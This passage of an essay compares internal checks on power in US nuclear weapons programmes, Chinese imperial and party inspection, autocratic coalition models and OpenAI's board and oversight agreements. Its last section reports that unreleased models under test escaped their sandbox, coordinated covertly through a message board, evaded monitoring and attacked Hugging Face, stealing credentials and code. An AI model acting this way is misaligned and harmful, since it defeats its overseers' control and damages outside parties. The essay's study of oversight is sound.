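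It is also hard to separate the effect of Congress from the end of the Cold War. By 1990 old bombs had much less military value, so less was lost by retiring them. *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, from the Los Alamos Study Group, another campaign group, reports that retirements went a long way towards resolving the panel's concerns. The SRAM is the clearest evidence that outside pressure mattered on its own, because Cheney acted within weeks of the articles and hearings. He might still have decided differently in 1983, during the Cold War.

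The weapons' nuclear safety record is too short to show that the delays were reasonable. The physicist Ray Kidder, in *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, a report for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called the record perfect because no accident had ever caused a nuclear explosion. The Defense Department lists 32 serious accidents involving nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. If they were all alike, zero explosions in 32 accidents would be compatible (at the usual 95% confidence level) with a true risk as high as 9% per accident, far above Walske's standard of one in a million.

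### Mercury, a lawsuit and a raid

Pollution at the weapons plants better fits the thesis that internal checks depend on outside ones. The Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used huge quantities of mercury to process lithium for hydrogen bombs. In 1977 its staff compiled a secret inventory of the mercury lost. The public learned the figure only six years later, in May 1983, after a local newspaper asked for the document. The Energy Department then admitted that the plant had released or could not account for about two million pounds since 1950.

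Congress held a hearing in Oak Ridge that July, and by February 1984 the department had a plan for managing the site's pollution. Two environmental groups also sued, and the state of Tennessee joined them. Chief Judge Robert Taylor (1984), in *Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation, Inc. v. Hodel*, described wastes containing mercury, chromium, cadmium and other pollutants that leaked or flowed into groundwater and streams. The plant's water pollution permit covered four discharge points, but the plant was also discharging without a permit from three waste sites and more than 200 pipes.

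The Energy Department argued that the federal hazardous-waste law did not apply to Y-12 at all. It said the Atomic Energy Act let it set its own standards, kept the states out and protected secret information that the waste law might force it to disclose. A Justice Department opinion written after the suit began was narrower. It suggested that the Energy Department could show that "particular aspects" of the law should not apply.

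Taylor rejected the department's position and ruled that the waste law covered everything except nuclear and radioactive materials. He would not order the release of weapons secrets, but he found that the department had merely asserted that compliance would expose them. If the law did conflict with secrecy, the department could ask the president for an exemption, which it had apparently never done. Secrecy had kept regulators away from the plant for years partly because nobody had made the department justify it.

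Taylor imposed no injunction or fines, because Y-12 was essential to national defence and the department had begun to reduce the damage. He did order the department to apply for permits, many of which it had already applied for after the suit began. Gesell and Reyes were also cautious in the remedies they ordered. Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, an activist newsletter, reported that a later federal rule put non-radioactive hazardous chemicals at the department's sites under federal and state environmental regulators. The department or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission still regulated the radioactive part of mixed waste. By the mid-1990s, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Environmental Compliance*, outside regulators were issuing permits and inspecting operations at Oak Ridge.

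In 1987 a House panel called the weapons plants unsafe for their workers. The department's head of safety, Mary Walker, told the Los Angeles Times, in *Workers' Lives Imperiled, House Panel Says*, that the department had not consistently applied "aggressive oversight". In 1988 Congress required the department's contractors to follow the department's safety rules to keep their government cover for nuclear accidents. It also created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The board later wrote (2002) that the public and Congress had lost trust in the department's "self-policing". The board could investigate and make public recommendations, but the energy secretary could reject them.

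On June 6, 1989, agents of the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made the plutonium cores of warheads, to look for evidence of environmental crimes. Rockwell, the company that ran the plant, pleaded guilty in 1992 and paid $18.5 million, but prosecutors charged no individuals. *Sierra Club v. U.S. Dept. of Energy* (Babcock, 1991) addressed a separate suit, filed in 1989, in which the Sierra Club asked a court to stop alleged violations of the waste law at the plant. The plant stopped making cores later in 1989 and never resumed, which interrupted production of the W88 warhead. The shutdown was about as severe a penalty as an outside enforcer could have imposed, although safety problems at the plant contributed to it along with the criminal investigation.

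Cleaning up Rocky Flats took until 2005 and cost about $7 billion. In recent years, the Energy Department has estimated its remaining environmental liabilities across all its sites at more than $500 billion. Much of this liability dates from when the AEC answered to almost nobody. For example, according to the Belfer Center's account, workers buried thousands of kilograms of plutonium-bearing waste in shallow trenches in Idaho, Washington and elsewhere.

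Internal checks probably worked better on weapon safety than on pollution because Sandia's engineers had far more leverage over new weapons than health and environmental staff had over the plants. A plant could keep producing if managers ignored those staff, and the damage fell mainly on neighbours and later taxpayers. Professional pride may also have been stronger among people who would have felt responsible for an accidental nuclear explosion.

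### Where an AGI developer would differ

Even at its most secretive, the weapons complex was within reach of outside enforcers, because it needed money from Congress every year. In 1994 the deputy defense secretary complained that the Energy Department was too weak politically to get enough money for the weapons plants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Aides See Perils in Stewardship of A-Arms*. Elected politicians also had power over whether the department existed at all. Ronald Reagan campaigned in 1980 on abolishing it, according to Fehner (1998), *The U.S. Department of Energy and the Cold War*. A sole AGI developer that earned its own revenue might not depend on a legislature in this way.

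The weapons programme also needed tens of thousands of people, including engineers who were very hard to replace. Any of them could brief a senator, talk to a reporter or refuse to sign a document, though at some risk to their careers or liberty. If AI systems did most of a developer's work, far fewer people would know about a problem, and the developer's leaders would lose less by ignoring those who did.

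The Defense Department was the customer for the weapons, and a separate civilian agency built them. That split gave Shay somewhere to take his objection to the Navy's plan. A single company that built, tested and used its own AI systems would have no such split unless someone created one.

Finally, the complex left physical evidence outside its sites. Bombers crashed in other countries and mercury got into a public creek, so outsiders eventually had something to investigate even when no insider told them anything. Misuse of an AI system inside its developer might leave nothing comparable for outsiders to find.

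## Inspectors and rival offices under a single ruler

China has employed inspectors to watch its officials for about two thousand years. For nearly all of that time it has had no independent courts, elected legislature or free press, the kinds of outside enforcers that eventually intervened at the American weapons plants. Its inspectors have often punished a ruler's subordinates harshly, but they have seldom restrained the ruler. Economists and political scientists have also asked whether a ruler's own supporters could restrain him without outside help.

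### Censors and emperors

Chinese dynasties employed officials, known in English as censors, to investigate and accuse other officials. Their job had little to do with banning books. The historian Guy explains that the English word comes from an analogy with ancient Rome, which also had an official who pointed out where practice fell short of ideals.

Under the Tang dynasty (618–907), one group of officials investigated corruption and another remonstrated with the emperor. According to a traditional description quoted by Taiwan Today, the remonstrators warned the emperor about defects in administration, incompetent officials and mismanaged ministries. Even by this account, they mostly criticized other people's failings rather than the emperor's own.

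By the Ming dynasty (1368–1644), the same officials did both jobs. Many were young and held low ranks, but they could write directly to the emperor to accuse a minister or criticise the emperor himself. Hucker's *The Censorial System of Ming China* (1966) is the main English study of the Ming system.

But the emperor appointed the censors and could demote, exile or kill them. In 1524 about two hundred officials, including censors, protested at a palace gate against the Jiajing emperor's plan to give his dead father imperial honours. His guards beat well over a hundred of them, more than a dozen died, and the emperor went ahead with his plan.

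Censors also needed the emperor's support to bring down a powerful subordinate. In 1624 Yang Lian, a senior censor, accused the eunuch Wei Zhongxian of twenty-four crimes, but the Tianqi emperor trusted Wei, and Yang was tortured and died in prison the next year. A later emperor, Kangxi, supported the censors against his own favourite, Mingju. In 1687 Kangxi restored their right to bring charges without naming their sources, and Mingju complained that no such rule had existed before the late Ming. The following year the censor Guo Xiu impeached Mingju, and Kangxi removed him from office.

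The strongest example of censors checking an emperor is probably the succession dispute under Wanli, who wanted to pass over his eldest son for a younger one. Censors and other officials protested for about fifteen years, without help from any court or newspaper. Wanli punished many of them, but in 1601 he gave way and made the eldest son crown prince. However, an heir needs officials to accept him once his father is dead, and Wanli could not replace the whole bureaucracy. On most other questions he could manage without the officials who objected, and for years he left their reports unanswered and many government posts empty.

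### The party's investigators

The Communist Party, which has governed China since 1949, has a Central Commission for Discipline Inspection that investigates party members for corruption and for breaking party rules, including rules on political loyalty. In 2018 China extended the system to public employees outside the party by creating a National Supervisory Commission, which shares offices and staff with the party commission. The two commissions can hold a suspect for months without a lawyer. They can also punish people themselves, which an American inspector general cannot do.

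China's discipline inspectors opened 800,000 cases and punished 680,000 people in the first nine months of 2026, according to the official figures in 宋 (2026), *1至9月全国纪检监察机关立案省部级及以上干部73人*. The new cases included 73 officials with at least the rank of a provincial governor or minister. That was down from 90 in the same months of 2025, but cases one rank lower rose from 3,704 to 4,203, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官方公布1-9月纪检监察机关立案省部级及以上干部73人* (2026). Cao's *China's anti-graft efforts deepen in 2025, with 115 senior officials probed* (2026) reports that the inspectors opened cases against 115 of the most senior officials in 2025 as a whole, 42 more than in 2024.

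Most of the people the inspectors deal with are treated leniently. The system has four grades of response, from a warning or a talk up to the treatment of suspected serious crimes. Half of the 1.385 million responses in the first nine months of 2026 were in the mildest grade and about 4% were in the gravest. The inspectors also investigate their own staff. Yang (2026) reported that they opened cases against 4,119 of them in 2025 and penalised 3,763.

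Some of the officials punished were very powerful. Zhou Yongkang, who ran China's security services and sat on the Communist Party's top committee until 2012, was sentenced to life in prison in 2015. We can't tell from the figures whether the leadership picked its targets for corruption or for disloyalty, but either way the inspectors clearly frighten officials.

There is no public record of the commission ever investigating a serving party leader, but the leader influences its work. In January 2025 Xi Jinping opened its annual meeting by calling corruption the biggest threat to the party, according to The Standard's *China files more than 4000 disciplinary cases against officials in 2024*. In 2018 the legislature gave inspectors power over more officials by establishing the supervisory commission through a constitutional amendment, and the same amendment abolished the two-term limit on the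 presidency.

*Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* explains this pattern by arguing that formal bodies such as legislatures and courts cannot easily restrain a dictator, because they respond to the interests of whoever appoints their members. A ruler still has good reason to want strong inspectors. Egorov and Sonin (2024) argue that dictators need information to survive, yet almost always end up surrounded by loyal but incompetent subordinates who fail to supply it. Inspectors can tell a ruler what his governors are hiding, which was also part of Katyal's case for overlapping offices. But his need for this information gives him no reason to let anyone inspect him.

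### How supporters can hold a ruler to a promise

The people who put a ruler in power may restrain him better than his inspectors can. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008), Roger Myerson, an economist at the University of Chicago, worked out when this is possible. Anyone who wants to seize power needs supporters, whom Myerson calls captains, to fight for him, and he promises to pay them once he rules. After he wins, he would rather keep the money, and no outside body can make him pay. If the captains foresee this, they won't fight for him. So even a selfish ruler can benefit from giving his supporters some way to punish him.

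The captains have to fight again whenever a challenger appears. A captain will do so only if his yearly pay is at least

c(λ + δ) / q

where c is what a battle costs him, λ is the average number of challenges a year, δ is the rate at which he discounts future income, and q is the ruler's chance of winning. Pay has to rise if battles are costly or the ruler is likely to lose.

In Myerson's numerical example, ruling brings in 90 a year. A battle costs each captain 5, challengers arrive once every five years on average, and the discount rate is 5%. The ruler and his challengers each have 30 captains, so each side wins half the time. Each captain therefore needs 5 × 0.25 / 0.5 = 2.5 a year. Paying all 30 takes 75 and leaves the ruler 15. That income is worth 100 to him today, after allowing for discounting and the risk of defeat.

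Suppose he stops paying. If the captains meet regularly, they all learn that he has cheated and refuse to fight for him again. But he keeps the whole 90 a year until the next challenger arrives and beats him. That is worth 360, which is more than 100, so he cheats. Myerson calls this a weak court (a gathering of supporters, not a tribunal). In a strong court, the ruler is challenged as soon as the captains lose confidence in him, and he falls at once. Cheating is then worth nothing, so he pays.

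Myerson also considered an absolute ruler, whose captains never share information with each other. Using the same numbers, he calculated the largest rival force each kind of ruler could face and still recruit anyone.

| Kind of ruler | What happens after he cheats one captain | Largest rival force he can recruit against |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Only that captain deserts him | About 12 captains |
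| Weak court | All the captains refuse to fight the next challenger | About 16 captains |
| Strong court | He falls immediately | About 38 captains |

In this example, competition raises each side's force to 30 captains, so only a ruler with a strong court can recruit anyone. Rulers without one lose because nobody believes their promises.

Captains also have reason to complain honestly. A captain who is still being paid would lose that pay if he destroyed the regime with a false complaint. If the ruler has cheated him, he has no pay left to lose by complaining. He may not even need to speak, because the other captains will notice if he stops coming to court.

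Under the weak court, a strike can achieve little against a secure ruler. The share of revenue that he can credibly promise his supporters is always less than qλ/(δ + λ), which is 40% in the example, but the captains need 83%. If challengers came only once in fifty years, the limit would fall to about 14%. A sole AGI developer by definition has no rival of equal strength, so its staff could not count on a challenger to make a strike effective and would need to be able to stop its leaders themselves.

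The argument fails if the ruler can replace his captains freely, because he then has no reason to pay the old ones when new ones will fight the next battle. Myerson therefore expects a court to watch whom the ruler recruits. New supporters also need the court's acceptance. Otherwise, nobody will react if the ruler cheats them.

A ruler's court mainly protects its own members. The ruler can mistreat people whom his courtiers regard as outsiders without losing the courtiers' trust. When supporters share power equally, they prefer to keep their numbers down, because each newcomer takes an equal share. In the example, such an oligarchy settles at 18 members instead of 30. But Myerson saw a way to wider protection, since courtiers can treat any rule, including a constitution, as part of their bargain with the ruler and abandon him if he breaks it. He described two historical cases in which protections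 for a ruler's supporters later extended to other people. He traced the English common law to Henry II's need, around 1160, to treat former supporters of both sides in a civil war equally. He also argued that the Song dynasty developed its civil-service system around 980 partly to share jobs fairly among courtiers from ten formerly separate kingdoms.

Stalin and Ivan the Terrible fit Myerson's model poorly, because both terrorised their own courtiers. Myerson replied that a ruler can do this by spreading so much suspicion that nobody dares to coordinate against him. Supporters who had expected this would never have helped him to power, so Myerson treated such tyrannies as exceptional cases in which early supporters misjudged their leader. But such mistakes are fairly common, and the check he describes does little to protect supporters who discover their mistake after they have lost the means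 to act together.

### What a council adds

In Myerson's model, the captains know when the ruler has cheated them, but a dictator's real allies often have to guess because so much happens in secret. An ally whose budget shrinks may not know whether the dictator is quietly taking power from him or the government is short of money. He may rebel by mistake or wait until it is too late to resist.

In *The foundations of limited authoritarian government*, Boix and Svolik (2013) argue that parties, legislatures and advisory councils make it easier for a dictator's allies to monitor him. A council that meets on fixed dates and decides appointments by known rules lets its members regularly see what the dictator is doing. If he cancels meetings or fills a post on his own, they all see it at once. An honest dictator benefits too, since his allies are less likely to mistake bad luck for betrayal. But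 the council works only if the allies can credibly threaten to rebel. When they can't, it becomes ineffective or breaks down.

In 1957 most members of the Presidium, the Soviet Communist Party's top committee, tried to remove Nikita Khrushchev as leader. He appealed to the larger Central Committee, military aircraft helped bring its members to Moscow, and he survived. By October 1964 his opponents had won the support of the Central Committee and the security service in advance. They called him back from holiday, and he lost office within two days. No court or newspaper played any part. The Presidium met in both years, so its meetings alone do not explain why he fell only in 1964.

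Chinese leaders reached a similar view of their own party. *When and Why Institutions Contribute to Authoritarian Stability* (Svolik 2012) opens with a passage from the party's 1981 resolution on its history under Mao Zedong. In it, the leaders admitted of democracy inside the party that "we drew up the relevant laws but they lacked due authority." The party had committees and rules when Mao built up his personal power, but his colleagues had no way to stop him that they were willing to use.

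Together, these models show what makes an arrangement self-enforcing, meaning that it lasts because each party inside it would lose by breaking it. All the ruler's allies must learn about a breach, or the quarrel stays between the ruler and the victim. They must also be able to act together, since nobody wants to rebel alone. Finally, their threat must be credible, so the ruler must stand to lose more from a rebellion than he gained from the breach, and the allies must be better off rebelling than giving in. Without outside enforcers, the override condition reduces to G > R, and R is large when these requirements are met.

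### Rival security forces

Many rulers try to prevent their supporters from acting together. One method is counterbalancing, in which a ruler builds up presidential guards, militias or armed police outside the army's command. Political scientists have tested it more thoroughly than almost any other kind of rivalry inside a government, because coups and their outcomes are easy to observe.

De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d’état*, combined sixteen case studies with statistics on rulers' rival forces from 1960 to 2010. Existing data was patchy, so she compiled her own from more than 1,200 sources. She found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers with rival forces. Such forces might make it harder for plotters to coordinate, or they might give some soldiers a reason to resist, and her evidence mainly supported the second explanation. A coup can succeed almost without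 fighting if every unit expects the others to go along, but a presidential guard may resist because it could lose everything if its president falls.

Rival forces did not reduce the number of attempts, however. *Coup-Proofing: Latent Concept and Measurement* describes conflicting findings from other studies. Powell (2012) found that the number of ground forces made no significant difference, while paramilitary forces reduced both attempts and successes. Böhmelt and Pilster (2015) found that the effect changed direction once a country had two forces of roughly equal strength. A coup researcher reviewing De Bruin's later book for the *Journal of Peace Research* was also unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups, and wanted to know whether her result on coup success would hold under other measures.

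Rulers who fear a coup have the most reason to create rival forces, so coups may be common where such forces exist even if the forces deter some of them. A new guard can also provoke the army. In Ghana, Kwame Nkrumah built up a presidential guard that army officers resented, partly because it was better equipped. The officers overthrew him in February 1966 while he was abroad. Some of the guard fought back for a few hours.

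De Bruin's main result shows that armed insiders will sometimes resist an illegal seizure of power without a judge's order. But they usually resist the ruler's opponents. Rival forces also make coups more likely to fail, which weakens the threat that Myerson's strong court depends on. De Bruin studied coups against rulers, so her results do not show whether a guard or militia would resist a ruler who seized more power for himself. A force whose commander owes his job to that ruler would probably not resist him.

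### What a rival has to hold

Whether rivals restrain or protect a ruler therefore depends on what they control. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions constrain an autocrat only when they shift power away from him. A senior government post can do this, unlike a seat on a powerless committee, because the holder gains money, prestige and supporters of his own. Over time he becomes a plausible replacement for the ruler, who has to treat him as one.

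A ruler may refuse to share power at all because, as Paine points out, sharing it also makes rivals more dangerous. An ally with his own soldiers can enforce the bargain, but he can also use them to take everything. Sharing power therefore does not always solve the problem of promises that nobody trusts. Paine notes that monarchs in China and the Middle East kept land from hereditary lords more successfully than their European contemporaries did. A Chinese censor who criticised the emperor thus had no estate or private army to protect him, and the emperor could replace him.

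These works imply that rivals restrain a ruler when each holds something he needs and cannot quickly replace. The discipline commission doesn't meet this condition, because the party leadership controls its senior appointments. Wanli's officials met it over the succession, since he could not replace them all. Sandia's engineers met it when the military wanted a new weapon, but not when it wanted to keep an old one. Overlapping offices like those Katyal proposed meet it only if they control something the president can't hand to someone else. Plans to split control of AI systems, discussed later, face the same difficulty.

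An official's leverage over a ruler depends as much on how fast the ruler can replace him as on whether he can be replaced. This is partly why officials failed to stop Nixon in 1973 but got Bush to change course in 2004. Even a rival who is hard to replace can lose that leverage if he gives the ruler time to train a successor or build a second force.

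## OpenAI's internal overseers, 2023 to 2026

The directors of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had the power to dismiss their chief executive, whereas a Chinese censor could criticise an emperor but not dismiss him. The directors used this power in November 2023, but four days later they agreed to take him back, and three of the four who had voted against him left the board. OpenAI's overseers have since gained much stronger legal backing, mostly from the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Its internal checks can therefore be compared before and after outsiders supported them, although the company's technology, wealth and directors also changed in those years.

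### Four votes against 745 signatures

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Its researchers soon needed far more computing power, and in 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. The nonprofit's board kept control of the whole enterprise, and investors had no vote in choosing directors. The 2016 bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director in writing, without warning or a formal meeting.

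By November 2023 the board was down to six people. Chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, did not. At the request of other directors, Sutskever had prepared a report on Altman's leadership. In it he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", according to the Californian news site Piedmont Exedra (2026), which covered Sutskever's court testimony about the report. On November 17 Sutskever and the three outside directors voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he quit the company the same day.

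Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and built supercomputers for it, got almost no notice of Altman's firing. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that within 24 hours Microsoft had done the legal work for a new subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and potentially many of their colleagues, according to The American Bazaar. Microsoft then announced that it had hired the two men, and it offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI.

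On November 20, 745 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening mass resignations unless the board stepped down. (Good Morning America reported nearly all of 800.) Sutskever also signed. He testified that he had feared the instability would destroy OpenAI and called his change of heart "a Hail Mary."

On November 21, the board agreed to rehire Altman. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner lost or gave up their seats. D'Angelo stayed. The technology executive Bret Taylor joined as chair, and the economist Larry Summers joined as a member.

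### Why the power to dismiss was not enough

The directors had the legal authority to remove Altman. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion", though Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". But a court could only have confirmed that Altman no longer held his job. It would not have ordered 745 employees to stay, and without them the directors would have controlled very little.

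At OpenAI the insiders used their leverage, R in the override condition, against the overseers. About 97% of the staff signed a letter threatening to resign, as Justice Department officials had in 2004, but this time the threat protected the leader. Microsoft also made it much easier to carry out. The officials in 2004 would simply have lost their jobs, whereas OpenAI's employees had an offer from a company that already supplied their computers and held a licence to use their technology.

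Employees could have signed the letter out of loyalty, financial interest or fear, so their signatures don't show that they believed Altman had been honest. The directors had told them almost nothing beyond a public statement that he had not been "consistently candid". The dismissal endangered a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion, from which many employees hoped to profit. McCauley testified that directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup" (Piedmont Exedra). Toner later said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman.

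The directors also handled the dismissal badly. WilmerHale found that they rushed it, gave key stakeholders no advance notice, did not let Altman answer their concerns, and did not expect to destabilise the company. They might have prevailed if they had first won over Microsoft and the senior managers, as Khrushchev's opponents did in 1964 after lining up support they had lacked in 1957. But they had a reason for secrecy. McCauley testified, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." A chief executive with a week's warning could have organised the staff before the vote instead of after it.

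It is still unclear whether this was a dispute about safety. WilmerHale concluded that the board acted because of a breakdown in trust, not out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. In his report, however, Sutskever accused Altman of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence." Both accounts could be right, because part-time directors depend on a chief executive for most of what they know about safety, so a breakdown in trust can also be a safety problem. The WilmerHale summary also deserves some caution, since members of the board that replaced the old one commissioned and published it. The overseers lost, but the episode doesn't settle whether they were right to dismiss Altman.

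No court, legislature or regulator intervened in the few days between OpenAI's board firing Sam Altman in November 2023 and his return. The press covered the dispute closely, but publicity did not help the directors, who would not explain their decision. The most influential outsider was Microsoft, an investor, which sided with Altman. The thesis that internal checks depend on outside institutions is about bodies that can punish a leader, so it does little to explain cases where outsiders help a leader keep power.

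Afterwards OpenAI tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. But it disbanded its Superalignment Team, which studied how to keep very powerful AI under control, shortly after Sutskever left in May 2024. Late that year it dissolved its AGI Readiness Team. Rosie Campbell, a former member of that team, testified that she had worried about the new directors because they lacked their predecessors' experience with safety.

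### What two attorneys general obtained

In 2024 OpenAI planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The board that had dismissed Altman would then have run only the charity.

The elected attorneys general of Delaware and California both had a say in OpenAI's recapitalization. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in that state. Delaware's Kathy Jennings opened her review in October 2024, hired her own lawyers and financial adviser, and worked with California's Rob Bonta. In 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all.

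Jennings's office credits her and Bonta with the reversal in a press release, which is not a neutral source, and other people had also objected to the plan. But both officials could have gone to court, and Bonta won concessions before he told Fortune (2025) that his office would "not be in court opposing" the revised version. This is good evidence that outside bodies stop leaders from abolishing internal checks, because OpenAI's leaders had proposed to remove one and gave up the idea while two enforcers were examining it.

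Under the final deal of October 2025, the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, took a stake of about 26%, which CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) valued at $130 billion. Nadella has acknowledged that Microsoft's stake is larger. But the Foundation also holds special shares that give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them, so its control doesn't depend on the size of its stake.

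The most important internal check in the deal is the Safety and Security Committee. California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, sets out its position:

- It is a committee of the nonprofit's board, not of the company's.
- It can require safety measures, up to halting the release of a model, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
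- The company has to give it, by contract, "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security.
- Its chair may not be one of the company's directors, but can attend all their meetings and receives the information they regularly receive, plus anything more they are given on safety and security.

Zico Kolter remained chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee after the restructuring. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by critics of the restructuring, noted that the attorneys general defined those questions to include everything the committee's members decide in that role. A director who votes to hold back a profitable model therefore has a legal defense if investors complain.

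On paper, this committee is stronger than most of the internal checks in American government. An inspector general can only report a problem, and a president can overrule the Office of Legal Counsel, but the committee can block a product's release. But its members have little protection. The memorandum does not shield Kolter from removal. In September 2026 he was still the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's, so the directors he is supposed to restrain could probably replace him. The memorandum requires OpenAI to give California advance notice of a material change to the committee's authority, but not of a change to its membership.

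Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", since he saw no sign that it had ever made the business follow its values. His criticism slightly overlooks 2023, when the nonprofit's board did try to impose its will on the business. But that attempt is hardly reassuring, because the directors had all the formal control they needed and still lost after staff threatened to leave. Nothing in the 2025 agreement would stop staff from making the same threat again.

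### How anyone would enforce the agreement

The memorandum is a contract between OpenAI and the state of California, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent. The San Francisco Superior Court decides disputes about it. OpenAI must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to certain major steps, such as a change of control, a change to the company's mission, or a reduction in the rights attached to its special shares. The attorney general can hire experts to examine these proposals at OpenAI's expense. Senior managers must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of one of the nonprofit's committees twice a year. Delaware separately gets advance notice of significant changes in governance.

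These terms suit slow threats, such as a plan to sell the company or rewrite its charter, better than dangerous decisions made quickly. The 21-day rule does not cover starting a training run, releasing a model or discovering that an AI system has broken out of a test. The agreement sets no fines and gives no rights to committee members or employees. If they thought the company was breaking the agreement, they would have to persuade the attorney general to act.

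The extent of the committee's own power is also unclear. Its explicit power to halt applies to the release of a model or system. Its approval right is broader and might cover training and internal testing, but that right is in a separate contract that OpenAI has not published. This matters because a developer can do serious harm with a model before releasing it, as OpenAI found out in 2026.

The committee needs information and staff as well as authority. Under the memorandum, Kolter receives the information that the company's directors receive, so if managers keep a problem from them, he may not hear of it either. The agreement requires the company to supply the nonprofit, without charge, with the staff and resources it reasonably needs, and lets the nonprofit's board settle any dispute over what is reasonable. This clause would be powerful if the board wanted to use it. Not For Private Gain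 (2026) found no public sign that anyone oversees the company full-time. The committee's members are all part-time directors. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

Not For Private Gain was written by people who work for two advocacy groups, Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and who thought the restructuring was a major loss for the public. It still rated 13 of the 20 commitments it checked as met or presumably met, and only three as potentially broken. But eight of those 13 ratings presume compliance, because no public information confirmed it. The attorneys general may know more from their private meetings, but outsiders can't tell whether they ask hard questions there.

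### A lawsuit that came too late

Elon Musk had also tried to hold OpenAI to its mission, through the courts. He helped found the nonprofit, gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued, claiming that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a business for their own benefit. According to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, he wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring. Even part of this would have been a far heavier penalty than anything in the attorneys general's agreements.

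After three weeks of testimony, a jury in Oakland took less than two hours on May 18, 2026, to find that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed the claims. According to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), the jury found that any harm to Musk occurred before the cut-off dates, which ranged from August 2021 to August 2022 depending on the claim. Musk said he would appeal.

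OpenAI called the suit an attempt to sabotage a competitor, and Musk does own a rival, xAI. His motives don't affect whether the charity's promises bind it, but that question is still open. For now, the attorneys general are the only outsiders with an agreed way to enforce those promises. Musk also had to sue within a time limit. He argued that he understood the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023, and OpenAI answered that someone so close to its early years should have known sooner. Such limits can make it hard to rely on courts as enforcers, because when a developer changes gradually and in private, outsiders may not have enough evidence to sue until the deadline has passed.

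The trial was more useful for making facts public. Sutskever, McCauley and Nadella testified under oath about 2023. Kolter testified that the Safety and Security Committee had twice formally asked for a model's release to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had caused delays at other times. He said nobody at the company had resisted.

Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that OpenAI's internal checks sometimes work quietly. As far as anyone outside can tell, no journalist or judge was pressing for the delays he described, and the public learned of them only because a lawyer asked. The delays are evidence against the claim that internal checks get all their force from outside, but it is hard to say how strong that evidence is. Kolter did not explain which models he meant or how long they waited, and a company may accept a short delay without complaint because it does little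 harm to its business. Two attorneys general also back the committee, which may be one reason nobody argued. No public case has yet tested whether the committee can stop a release that the company badly wants.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's internal checks failed in a case unrelated to a release, while the company was testing the hacking skills of unreleased models in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the events from OpenAI's own reports, a talk by its researchers and press coverage.

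About two months earlier, models in training had found a way to reach the internet without permission. From May 12, AI agents (systems that carry out many-step tasks by themselves) that were supposed to work separately were leaving messages for each other on an improvised board inside OpenAI's systems. A team at OpenAI noticed this in May but did not understand what it meant. On June 27, staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required." On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it, which happened to wipe the message board. Three days later, OpenAI resumed the tests, and the agents found another way to communicate.

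The models then got back onto the internet and spent a weekend attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They took more than 17,000 actions, ran code on the company's servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code. Hugging Face went to the police and disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI did not realise that its own models were responsible until after that disclosure, about a week after the attack, and it said so publicly on July 21.

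Employees saw several warning signs, underestimated them and carried on, without any leader having to override an inspector. OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but the company acknowledged that these monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident." Nobody outside the company has established whether the Safety and Security Committee knew about the earlier escapes. The committee either did not know, and so could not use its authority to call a halt, or knew and apparently let the tests continue.

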